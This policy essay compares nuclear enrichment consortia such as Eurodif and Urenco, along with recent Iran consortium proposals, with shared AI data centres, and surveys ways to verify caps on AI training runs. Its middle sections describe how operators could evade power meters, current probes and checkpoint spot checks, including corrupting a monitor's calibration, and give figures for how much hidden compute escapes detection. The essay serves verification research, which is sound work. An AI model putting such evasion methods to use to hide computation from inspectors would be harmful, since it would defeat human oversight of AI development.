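Iran's shares in Eurodif gave it very little power over the plant in southern France once the two governments had become enemies. They gave Iran a claim to argue over for a decade, but no fuel and no right to see what France was doing with the plant. Iran did break the contract first, by cancelling its orders and stopping payment, and a commercial supplier would have responded much as Eurodif did. It is also hard to know how sincere Iran is when it cites Eurodif as a reason to enrich its own uranium, because a government that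 wanted enrichment for other reasons would have found the dispute a convenient grievance.

Italy, by contrast, complained that it got too much uranium. It had built far fewer reactors than it was planning when it took its 23 per cent stake in Eurodif. Scheinman reports that Italy still had to accept and pay for its full share, and that some Italian politicians wanted to leave. In the summer of 1980 the French partner, Cogema, agreed in principle to take over part of the Italian stake. That would cut Italy's stake to 16 per cent and raise Cogema's from 42 to 51 per cent.

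One partner had overestimated its needs and sold shares to the host, which ended up with a majority of a consortium it already operated, although nobody had cheated or intended to take control. With one state in control, Eurodif arguably stopped being a joint facility in the sense used here. The same could easily happen to a shared data centre, because forecasts of a country's computing needs are at least as uncertain as forecasts of reactor fuel needs were in 1973.

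### Urenco's return to national plants

Urenco moved in the same direction for a different reason. All three partners had spent heavily on their own centrifuges before they signed the treaty, and none wanted to write that money off by adopting another's design, so the plan for a common centrifuge soon failed. They also disagreed about when to build new plants and how to sell the output. Letting the country that wanted a plant pay for most of it was simpler, so the national share of each plant rose to 90 per cent.

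Hibbs and Rengifo write that ownership of Urenco has been split into thirds since its founding, which seems to contradict Scheinman's percentages. They are probably describing the parent company, while Scheinman's percentages are for the individual plants. A public register of Urenco's shareholders would therefore have shown equal ownership during years when each plant was overwhelmingly national. Judging how joint a facility is requires looking at who pays for that particular site and who runs it.

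The drift mattered for verification because, as Scheinman notes, a country's say in management depended on its financial share. When one country owned nine-tenths of a plant, its partners had less say in running it and less of the daily contact that was supposed to make cheating difficult. Urenco's defenders can fairly answer that the treaty, including each partner's veto, still applied throughout. The partners also eventually reversed the drift by putting the plants back under one owner.

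That answer is a good one, but it credits the treaty. An attempt to sell Urenco also suggests that the treaty provided the protection. In 2013 the British government, the Dutch government and the two German utilities were preparing to sell their shares, possibly to buyers in Canada, Japan or elsewhere. Hibbs and Rengifo judged that this was unlikely to help anyone get a bomb, because the governments would keep their treaty powers and new shareholders would have no access to the technology. The Dutch were more worried, and wanted the three governments to be able to approve new shareholders, suspend their votes and dismiss directors who created a security risk. Other sellers and would-be buyers objected that nobody would want shares on those terms, and the old owners still hold them.

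If Urenco could be sold to Canadian or Japanese investors without weakening its controls, then those controls came mainly from the partners' committee, which decided unanimously, rather than from shared ownership. Three governments could set up such a committee to supervise plants they did not jointly own.

### Submarine fuel for Britain

The treaty also had gaps, and a British request in June 2026 exposed the largest. On 29 June, Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to help re-establish a fuel cycle for military reactors. Britain's submarines run on weapons-grade uranium, but the country stopped making highly enriched uranium for military use in 1962. It has relied on the United States, which ended its own production in 1992 and has been using up old stocks, so Britain wants to make its own again.

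The Almelo treaty's ban on weapons-grade uranium covers only uranium for nuclear weapons and other explosives. A submarine reactor is not an explosive, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials points out, so the ban does not cover its fuel, even when the uranium is enriched enough for a bomb.

Britain could in theory use Urenco's existing plant at Capenhurst for military production. The treaty would keep the plant on the list of sites open to IAEA safeguards, but Britain, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, could legally withdraw the military material from safeguards. The panel thinks the other shareholders would be unlikely to accept this at a commercial plant. A separate British plant would be easier, because the treaty stops partners from using centrifuges commercially outside the consortium, and military production is not commercial. Such a plant would also fall outside the treaty's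 safeguards clause.

The later Treaty of Cardiff, which brought France into the centrifuge business, adds no restriction on Britain. Neither treaty explicitly gives the partners' committees the power to withhold centrifuges from a member or attach conditions to their supply.

Ownership gives the partners a power over this sale that the treaties do not. ETC would supply the machines, and Urenco and the French company Orano each own half of it, so the panel expects that the Netherlands, Germany or France could instruct its representatives to vote against the sale. This is probably the best example in Urenco's history of shares giving the partners influence beyond what the treaties provide.

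So far nobody has used that power. In a letter to parliament on the day of the announcement, the Dutch foreign minister wrote that Urenco was "obliged to cooperate", and that when the company was founded, Britain had reserved the right to use the technology for defence. The panel could not establish whether anyone had written that reservation down at the time. The Dutch government added that the British programme would contribute to the security of the Netherlands and its allies. Germany had made no public statement by July and seems to have made none since. France is unlikely to object, since its ETC centrifuges already enrich uranium for its naval reactors, though to a much lower level.

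Britain has had nuclear weapons since the 1950s, it made the request openly, and no one is diverting anything. Other countries may still wonder whether all the new uranium will go into submarines, and Britain would have to find some way of showing them. They cannot count on Britain's partners to raise the question. The panel notes that a decision about the centrifuges would formally be an internal company matter, so the public might never learn what the partners discussed or what conditions they set. Partners who are also military allies give other countries little assurance, because they may know exactly what is going on and approve of it.

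A compute treaty would have the same drafting problem. If it barred a shared data centre from one named military purpose, the host would still be free to pursue related ones and to build a separate site for them with the same equipment.

### Secret plants

The weaknesses so far all involve known plants. Shared ownership does not directly address undeclared plants, and a centrifuge hall the size of a conference room is easy to hide.

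A state that starts from reactor fuel has even less enrichment to do in secret. Making enough uranium for one bomb takes 5.4 tonnes of separative work from natural uranium, but only about 1.8 tonnes from reactor fuel enriched to 4 per cent. Starting from fuel at 3.5 per cent saves a little over 60 per cent of the work. A hidden hall of 1,000 centrifuges, each doing 5 kilograms of separative work a year, would need about 13 months to make the material for one bomb from natural uranium. Starting from 4 per cent fuel, it would need a little over four months and less than 700 kilograms of that fuel.

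If a state took fuel from an inspected plant, the accounts would show material missing, so inspectors would have a reasonable chance of noticing. The state could instead make bomb material elsewhere from its own natural uranium, though this would take longer. Inspectors would then have no such chance, because the declared plant's accounts would balance and its foreign staff would see nothing unusual.

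Iran is the best-known case. It began building an enrichment plant at Natanz in secret, and this became public in 2002. In 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed another plant under a mountain at Fordow, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran built both while it was still a shareholder in Eurodif through Sofidif, although Eurodif had given it a grievance. The machines it installed were derived from designs stolen at Urenco. Neither consortium gave anyone a way to see what Iran was building.

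Joint ownership does not reveal secret plants, but neither do inspections limited to declared national plants. Iraq hid a large weapons programme from the IAEA until the 1991 Gulf War, even though inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. Hidden plants are found through intelligence, records of unusual purchases, environmental samples and the right to search unexpected places. Joint ownership could make that search easier by reducing the number of lawful plants, but only if most countries join.

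### Few members and no binding rule

Most countries did not join, largely because the consortia were never designed to bring them in. The founders had mainly commercial aims, and none of the ventures required members to give up their own research on the technology, as Scheinman points out. He hoped that good experience with a joint plant might eventually persuade countries that they didn't need a national one, but the members had not agreed to go without one.

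The United States twice offered to share its uranium enrichment technology. In 1971 it offered its diffusion technology to a multinational group that would build a plant under safeguards, but it would not release the secret information needed to judge the plant's cost and performance until the group had committed to building it. Scheinman records that people called this buying a pig in a poke. The Europeans turned the offer down, and many suspected that Washington was trying to stop them from building an industry of their own. In 1974 the United States made a better offer that included centrifuges and dropped the offensive conditions. By then Urenco and Eurodif were under way, and their members did not want the distraction.

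Later efforts did little more than encourage shared arrangements. A 1978 US law called for talks on an International Nuclear Fuel Authority, but Glaser writes that the United States effectively abandoned the aim soon afterwards. The main exporting countries have agreed on guidelines under which suppliers "should encourage" buyers to accept multinational participation instead of a purely national enrichment plant, but buyers can refuse without breaking any rule.

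Glaser attributes the lack of interest to the existing fuel supply. When he was writing, in 2009, about 80 per cent of the world's nuclear electricity came from countries that either had enrichment plants or belonged to a consortium. The others could buy fuel from several reliable suppliers, so most of them did not need a guaranteed share in a joint plant. Existing and planned plants would also cover at least three-quarters of demand for the next two decades, which left little new capacity to share. Advocates would have had to persuade the owners of existing plants to hand over control, and Glaser saw no reason why they would.

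Compute may be more promising on this last point. The world's stock of AI chips is growing so quickly that most of the capacity that will exist in a few years has not been built yet, so partners could begin with new sites and leave existing ones alone. The current owners may not welcome the competition, however.

### The proposals for a consortium with Iran

The idea has recently had a much harder test in Iran. For more than 20 years, Iran has insisted on enriching uranium on its own soil, and the United States has tried to limit or stop it. A regional consortium seemed to offer both sides a way out, because Iran could say it was still enriching while the United States could say Iran was not doing it alone. Harici, a Turkish news site, traces the current version of the proposal to a 2023 article by the former Iranian diplomat Seyed Hossein Mousavian and the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel.

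Iran's foreign minister took up the idea at talks in Oman on 11 May 2025, proposing an enrichment consortium with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, possibly with American involvement, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*. The American envoy, Steve Witkoff, replied on 31 May with a written offer that also centred on a regional consortium.

Under the terms reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2025), Iran could build no new enrichment plants and would have to halt centrifuge research and dismantle important equipment for converting uranium. Its underground plants would stop work for an agreed period, while its above-ground plants could keep enriching uranium for reactor fuel, at first to no more than 3 per cent. Iran would also immediately accept the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The joint plant was there to make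 these terms acceptable to Iran, but nearly all of them limit Iran's national programme or open it to inspection, and they would have been just as useful to inspectors without a consortium.

The United States and Iran could not agree on where to put the consortium's enrichment plant. The United States wanted it outside Iran (Axios, *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer*, 2025). A senior Iranian official replied that a consortium inside the country might be worth considering but one outside it was "doomed to fail" (Axios, *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says*, 2025). On 4 June the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the American proposal and said that halting enrichment in Iran was "out of the question" (Sinaiee, *Island vibes?*, 2025).

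The dispute over the plant's location was about more than prestige, because the location would determine who kept the centrifuges if the partnership broke up. If the plant were in Iran, the Iranian government would keep them. Iran would own only a share of a plant built abroad and would depend on the host country for its fuel, as it had in Eurodif. Shared ownership did not settle who would have the plant after a falling-out, and each side had good reason to distrust the other on that point.

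Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites later that June. Some advocates thought the attacks strengthened the case for a consortium. Responsible Statecraft's *Let's make a deal* called one the most compelling path forward now that talks had collapsed. Iran later returned to the idea. On 22 February 2026, a senior official told Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, that Tehran would seriously consider joining a consortium, sending half of its most highly enriched uranium abroad and diluting the rest. The United States and Israel attacked again before the end of the month.

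The US and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June 2026 that dealt with Iran's stockpile but left enrichment to a final deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. The memorandum soon collapsed. Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) gives the main sticking points in early November as inspectors' lack of access and 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for up to 11 weapons if Iran enriched it further. Later that month the Saudi-owned channel Al Arabiya, as relayed by Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), reported a Qatari and Pakistani plan to cap enrichment in Iran at 3.67 per cent. The 2015 nuclear deal, which relied on inspected national plants, set the same limit. On 1 December a Qatari official was still trying to revive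 the talks after what Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026) describes as a months-long impasse.

No enrichment consortium with Iran exists, and the likely partners may be losing interest. In July 2026 President Trump approved a nuclear agreement that could let Saudi Arabia enrich uranium (Madhani, Price and Gambrell, 2026, *Trump approves nuclear agreement that may allow Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium*). If Saudi Arabia can enrich uranium through an agreement with the United States, it has less reason to share a plant with Iran.

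Iran is an extreme case, and countries that are not in armed conflict with each other might do better. But a consortium is needed most where states distrust each other, and Urenco's members were three friendly neighbours who already wanted to work together. The talks with Iran also stalled over issues that have to be settled before ownership, such as whether inspectors may enter and what happens to existing nuclear material.

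### Which failures came from ownership

Only the Eurodif disputes depended on joint ownership, because a national plant has no foreign partner to quarrel with and no foreign stake, such as Italy's, for the host country to buy. The Khan theft could have happened without joint ownership, but Urenco's sharing of designs made it worse. Partners can reduce both problems through better contracts and stricter vetting.

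The British case counts slightly in favour of joint ownership. If Britain had developed its centrifuges alone, it could have started making military fuel without asking anyone. As it is, three other governments at least have a vote. They may well not use it, but that is their choice as allies and would be the same under any form of ownership.

The failures that contributed most to the spread of nuclear weapons happened outside the shared plants. Pakistan built Kahuta and Iran built Natanz as national projects, and no treaty required either country to use a joint plant. Inspectors would have faced the same gap even if Urenco's plants had all been nationally owned and fully inspected. A better-run Urenco could have kept its designs away from Khan, but it could not have stopped a country that had its own designs from building an enrichment plant under a mountain.

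## What must an inspector establish about AI training, and can it be done at a nationally owned site?

Inspectors at an enrichment plant can test its product because reactor fuel is not secret. A data centre used for AI training produces model weights, which are what the developer most wants to protect, so inspectors there have to find out what the machines did without taking a copy of the weights.

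### Four claims to check

Suppose several states agree to cap the size of training runs and to require tests for dangerous abilities before a developer releases a large model. The owner of a site then has to show that it holds the number of chips it declared, that the declared computation is the one that ran, that the run stayed under the cap, and that the developer tested the real model.

The cap is the hardest of these to check because it concerns something that did not happen. An honest record of a permitted run proves little if the same chips were used the following month to extend it in secret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore treat the accuracy of a declaration and its completeness as separate problems. An inspector has to account for nearly all the time the chips were available. They add that a scheme is only about as strong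 as its weakest check, since a cheat will target that one. No check at the declared site can establish whether the owner also has hidden sites.

### Watching from outside

Satellite images don't expose the owner's secrets. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that these images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site that large needs cooling towers or big chiller plants, which are unusual on a fairly small building. One automated classifier they cite detected all the data centres above 10 megawatts in its sample but none below. Governments can use this method today without asking permission, but it shows only that a large site exists and roughly how big it is.

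A meter on the site's power cable would show more. In a typical large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls regularly. Serving users does not produce this pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether the pattern could be detected in five-minute recordings from a simulated data centre. With at least two readings a second, the method detected 96 per cent or more of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

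They then tried eight ways of hiding training. The best one, varying the amount of work in each beat, concealed training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale training, hiding also took about two to three and a half times as much computation to get the same result. These results are encouraging, but they come from synthetic data, and other equipment with a regular cycle could cause false alarms.

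Detecting training is much easier than measuring it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same researchers, found that a power meter alone could only weakly enforce a limit on FLOP. The energy an operation takes depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for something else.

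In the worst case consistent with their measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, an inspector using the meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule they designed to match the expected energy use hid work equal to 41 per cent of capacity. The worst-case figure fell to about 6 per cent when the inspector could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions on the operator.

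### Counting chips and talking to staff

Inspectors could start counting chips almost at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech version in which the owner declares its chips, inspectors visit to count them, and security cameras then record any that leave. The count sets an upper limit on the computation the site could have done, and every later check depends on that limit. The count also reveals the owner's capacity, but Baker and colleagues consider this much less sensitive than weights or code. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

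The difficulty of counting a data centre's hardware is mostly institutional. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares such a count with the itemised lists of nuclear material that states give the IAEA. A data centre's list could cover chips, memory, networking equipment and even cooling. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand the list.

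Inspectors on site can compare the cabling with the declared layout, fit seals and interview staff. A large secret run would probably need many engineers to keep it quiet. Baker and colleagues therefore rely on interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence for three of their six layers of verification. Governments know how to do all three, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state whose engineers were loyal or frightened.

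Letting people examine models or code is riskier for the owner because, as Harack, Trager and colleagues observe in *Verification for International AI Governance*, one can wipe a computer's memory after an inspection but not a person's. They consider barring former assessors from jobs with governments and major AI companies for some years. In the most extreme option, assessors would live and work for years in places without outside connections, which the researchers think unworkable in most cases. Microsoft and Huawei already use a milder arrangement, letting governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms.

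### Sensors and network taps

Instruments can monitor a site all day, and the owner can control what they transmit. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026), Kimpson reported a test with a current probe clamped to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. Kimpson recorded the current during permitted work (idling and serving a small model), then used software to flag anything that looked different. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among normal service, with a typical delay of three seconds.

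The weak point is the initial recording. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is making it, the software learns to treat training as normal. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used for calibration made one kind of hidden training undetectable, and the monitor raised no alarm that would have warned the inspector. Whoever makes the recording therefore needs real control over the machine at the time. The raw signal also poses a risk to the owner. Kimpson and colleagues note that other researchers have worked out a model's architecture from a chip's magnetic emissions, so a rival with the signal might learn more than whether training took place.

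A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a tap designed for the cables that connect a data centre with the outside world. The tap would give the inspector only a hash of the data, which is a short string computed from it. Anyone with the original data can reproduce the hash, but nobody can recover the data from the hash.

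The inspector keeps the hashes and later picks some at random, and the owner must bring the matching data to a secure facility for checking. A passive optical splitter, which contains no processor, lets the owner see everything the inspector receives. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the site handles.

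This would make it hard to send the results of secret work out through the cables. It would not prevent the work, and someone would still have to stop people from walking out with a storage drive. The device is only a design so far, although Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Baker and colleagues would also tap the connections between servers, which carry parts of the training computation. An inspector would learn more this way, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips.

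Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder measure for sites that promise to do no large training. Inspectors could have the owner divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still answer users' questions, because text needs little bandwidth, but the groups could not efficiently exchange the data that a large training run needs. Inspectors would not have to see any data or code.

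### Repeating part of the work

The most direct way to check a declared computation is to repeat part of it. During the run, the developer saves checkpoints, which are complete records of the training at a given moment, and hands over their hashes. The inspector then chooses an interval, loads the checkpoint from its start onto a trusted machine, repeats the training and compares the result with the checkpoint from its end. Because the developer has already handed over the hashes, it cannot alter a checkpoint after learning which interval the inspector chose. *OVIG* (2026) describes such a procedure.

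*ReplayAudit* (2026) applies the idea to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. It specifies that a checkpoint must give the inspector the weights, the running averages that determine the next adjustment to them, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the training data. The scheme lets the auditor see the model and the data, which is acceptable when a customer is checking on a contractor, but rival states would need a machine that both trusted and from which neither could remove the other's secrets.

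Repeating the work has other limits. Chips do not always produce identical results, so the inspector has to accept small discrepancies. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might pass a partial re-run with fake checkpoints for training it never did, and that inspectors would need extra tests to catch this. Finally, a re-run covers only the work the developer declared.

Cryptography might eventually replace the trusted machine, at least for some checks. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a statement about data without revealing the data. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to a model before the auditor chooses the test material, and then proves how the model scored without showing its weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards, producing the proof took 131 seconds and checking it took less than half a second. The proof covers only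 the test result, not how the developer trained the model. Harack and colleagues judged zero-knowledge proofs in general to be impractical at scale.

### Features built into the chip

An inspector would learn the most from a chip that recorded its own work. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, and that software could sign a record of every job. Another feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing each other's share. An inspector could use it to test a secret model with secret questions. The H100 already supports a version of confidential computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has tried such features in confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

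But the owner has the chip in its own building and may have strong reasons to break into it. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand a determined state. They cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's security features in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair flaws in finished hardware, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of compliant training among the tools that do not yet exist at the standard a treaty would need. Before accepting new features, several governments would also have to be satisfied that nobody had hidden anything else in the chip.

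### One run, from declaration to spot check

To see how the methods fit together, suppose a treaty caps training runs at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a nationally owned site has 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the chips average 40 per cent of their top speed, the site does about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.

The developer declares a 50-day run of about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP and submits a training plan containing the data, the code, the settings and the source of the random numbers for the starting weights. Under one option that Harack and colleagues describe, a secure computer checks the plan for anything forbidden, such as data on biological weapons, and only then issues a licence that unlocks the chips. Inspectors have already counted the chips and fitted their meters.

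During the run, the developer saves a checkpoint every ten minutes, about 7,200 in all, and gives the inspector a hash of each one. Afterwards the inspector draws 300 of the intervals at random. The developer sends the matching checkpoints and data to the trusted machines, which check the hashes and rerun the training for those intervals. If the developer falsified 1 per cent of the intervals, the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one of them.

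Those 300 intervals add up to 50 hours of the original run, or about 4 per cent of it. A trusted cluster of 10,000 H100s would need three weeks to repeat them. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $300 million. Checking 60 intervals instead would take about four days, but the inspector would have the same chance of detecting falsification only if the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the run. Spot checks need far less computing than the run itself, but they still require a substantial data centre that both sides trust.

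So far the inspector has confirmed the declared run, but not that the developer stayed under the cap. Another eight days of training would take the same model over 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a cheating developer would leave those days out of the declaration. If the site's operators say it spent the next 40 days serving users, the inspector has to confirm this using power readings, network taps and spot checks on the service.

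If the A100 results from the power studies carried over, the schedule that hid 41 per cent of capacity would leave room for about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of secret work in those 40 days, five times the 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP that separates the declared run from the cap. Under the tightest restrictions, the developer could hide about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just short of what it needs to break the cap. The inspector could then just about rule out a violation during those 40 days, but would need far more access than a meter on the cable provides.

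Finally, the inspector must establish that the model has undergone the required tests. The developer runs them on the trusted machines, and the inspector uses the hash of the final checkpoint to confirm that the tested model is the one the training run produced. To confirm that the developer later offers users the same model, the inspector must also check the machines that serve it.

### How far away this is

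In a July 2025 study led from Oxford, Harack and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make verification hard. They assumed that developers could spread a large training run over many small sites with little loss, and that better algorithms could quickly reduce the compute a dangerous model needs. They also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too.

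On those assumptions, they concluded that states could not verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. They thought states could already verify agreements to pool resources. Their plan needs monitoring hardware in the data centres and a separate, secure data centre that both sides have checked. They are more hopeful about devices outside the chip than about new chip features. Engineers might build and install such devices after as little as several months of focused work, while new chip features would take years to spread through the world's stock of chips.

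Baker and colleagues are also hopeful about the long run. Besides the three layers that depend on people, they propose one based on chip features, one on network taps, and one that combines physical sensors with re-runs. Each layer could in theory be enough for verification by itself, so a cheater would have to evade all six. They found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect that cheaters could get around the chip features and devices until research advances substantially.

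Scher and Thiergart's survey, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also found that most methods needed years of research. It gives more weight to what governments could do in the meantime, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. This is probably right for counting chips but less convincing for checking the code that runs on them, since rivals that would let foreign inspectors into a data center might still refuse to let them read the code.

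"Five years of serious effort" is also a condition that the work so far has not met. The 2026 tests covered one H200, a simulated data centre, a device that has been designed but not built, and models far smaller than the leading ones. They are real progress, particularly on detecting hidden training, but none involved a large working site whose owner was trying to cheat.

None of the methods in these studies requires foreign states to own the inspected site. They need the owner's permission, some equipment in the building and, for re-runs, a trusted cluster elsewhere. A government could agree to all of that and keep the site entirely national, just as Brazil and Japan kept their enrichment plants national while admitting IAEA inspectors. The trusted cluster is the only part that rivals could hardly let a single state control, and it would be much smaller than the sites it served.

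### What governments can see now

Existing laws and promises give governments far less access than this. The European Commission perhaps has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). The Commission can therefore examine American models, but testing a model reveals little about what else the developer's chips were doing, so it cannot show that a declaration is complete.

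American states mostly require AI developers to produce documents. California makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will go further in 2028 by requiring annual independent audits. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any state.

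In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews.

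These auditors may learn a good deal, but the companies will hire them, and the reported terms do not mention sharing anything with other governments. A Chinese official who suspected that a data centre in Indiana had broken an agreed cap could not use any of these arrangements to demand a chip count, a power reading or a checkpoint, and neither could an American official who suspected the same of a site in China.

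## What would joint ownership add to inspection?

A Chinese official cannot demand a chip count at an American-owned data centre in Indiana. The official could perhaps get one if a Chinese company owned a third of the building, but a treaty could provide the same count without changing who owns the building.

A joint facility might be easier to check than a national site with the same chips and the same inspection treaty, because its partners have a standing right to enter, their staff work there and they share its records. They can also plan the monitoring equipment before construction starts, and they buy and test the hardware together. If shared sites replaced national ones, inspectors would also have fewer places to visit.

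### Entry and records

The right to enter a jointly owned facility comes from the agreement the partners sign with one another. Owning shares does not by itself give that right, as Iran found with Eurodif. Governments can put the same right in a treaty without joint ownership.

There are precedents for stationing inspectors permanently at sites they do not own. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, mention that the American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and that American slaughterhouses cannot operate unless a government inspector is present. In both cases a government supervises companies under its own law, which is much easier than supervising a rival's. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which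 for 13 years let the United States and the Soviet Union watch the gates of designated former missile plants on each other's territory. Inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray departing vehicles but could not enter the plants, which is less access than they would need at a data centre.

A more interesting advantage is shared records, which the partners in a joint facility need because they split the bill according to who used which chips and for how long. Suppose three partners each pay for 30,000 chips and one secretly uses 40,000. The other two are short 10,000 chips between them, so their jobs take longer and they have a reason to complain that is unrelated to arms control. At a national site, the inspector relies on a usage log written by the operator and loses no money if it is false.

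However, checking invoices only catches a partner that uses more than its share of the machines. If a partner does forbidden training on its own 30,000 chips, its bill will still match its share. The check also doesn't require joint ownership, since three companies with long leases at a national site would read their invoices just as carefully. A national operator can also send hashes of checkpoints and network traffic to every treaty member as it produces them.

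### Foreign staff

Shared staffing is probably the best argument for joint ownership. AI chips often fail, and Harack and colleagues point out that any work on the hardware is a risk to verification unless an inspector oversees it. They leave open how much efficiency a site would lose by having inspectors present for all such work. In a joint facility, every repair crew could include an engineer from a partner country as an ordinary member of staff.

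Foreign staff also make a conspiracy harder. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes depend on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal they are. At a joint site, the host government would have to hide the work from people whose careers and families are in another country, or find a pretext for sending them home. Their governments would notice if they were sent home.

How much these colleagues can see depends on their jobs. Someone who replaces chips or repairs the cooling can tell that a machine is busy but not what it is computing. The people who schedule jobs, hold the administrator passwords and control the network know far more, but those are the posts a host country would most want to fill with its own citizens. Harack et al. think governments could set up staff-based checks fairly quickly, but consider them less suitable as the main support for an agreement.

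A treaty could put foreign engineers in a national site without changing who owns it, but few companies seem likely to agree. A company that has spent $35 billion on a data centre will not want to give its passwords to engineers from a rival state. Partners who have paid two-thirds of the cost can insist that their own engineers work there and have the passwords. Ownership gives them bargaining power that would be hard to get from an inspection treaty. They may still not use it, as happened at Eurodif, where the other members let France run the plant.

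### The building and its hardware

A guarded entrance, sensors and cable routes are easier to plan from the start than to add later. If inspectors arrive during construction, they can also compare the building with its drawings while the walls are still open. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to be busiest in this early period. Inspectors would then return to make random checks, to respond when another state challenged the site, and to check hardware changes by the operator. Converting an existing data centre is possible, but having to check all of it could cancel out some of the savings.

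Partners who commission a building together can easily arrange all this, but the advantage comes from being involved at the design stage. The IAEA already gives guidance on designing nuclear plants that are easy to inspect, and a treaty could require the same of new data centres, whoever owned them. Such a rule would soon cover most of the world's compute. If the stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.5 times a year, the chips in use today will make up at most 16 per cent of the total in two years.

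Testing the monitoring equipment does require a shared building, though not a shared data centre. Suppose the United States and China both want to examine a network tap before someone installs it at a Chinese site. If they take turns testing it alone, each may suspect the other of adding something. Harack and colleagues propose a facility where both sides examine the device at the same time. The device can then go into a data centre regardless of who owns it.

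Rivals have developed such tools together before. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested seismic methods for checking compliance with a limit on underground nuclear tests, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recounts. They were still competing in weapons technology at the time.

Buying the AI chips together would help less. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip, except perhaps by methods that destroy it. If those methods work, partners could test a random sample. If someone had altered 1 per cent of the chips in a large order, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. At $30,000 per chip, destroying the sample would cost $9 million. A national owner could also let inspectors choose and destroy such a sample.

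### The inspection budget

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as possible now but labour-intensive, so fewer sites would help. As an invented example, suppose inspectors have 300 working days a year, one site has a hidden violation, and each day of inspection there has a 5 per cent chance of uncovering it. With 60 sites, each gets five days, and the chance of finding the violation is about 23 per cent. If the same chips are in six sites, each gets 50 days, and the chance rises to about 92 per cent.

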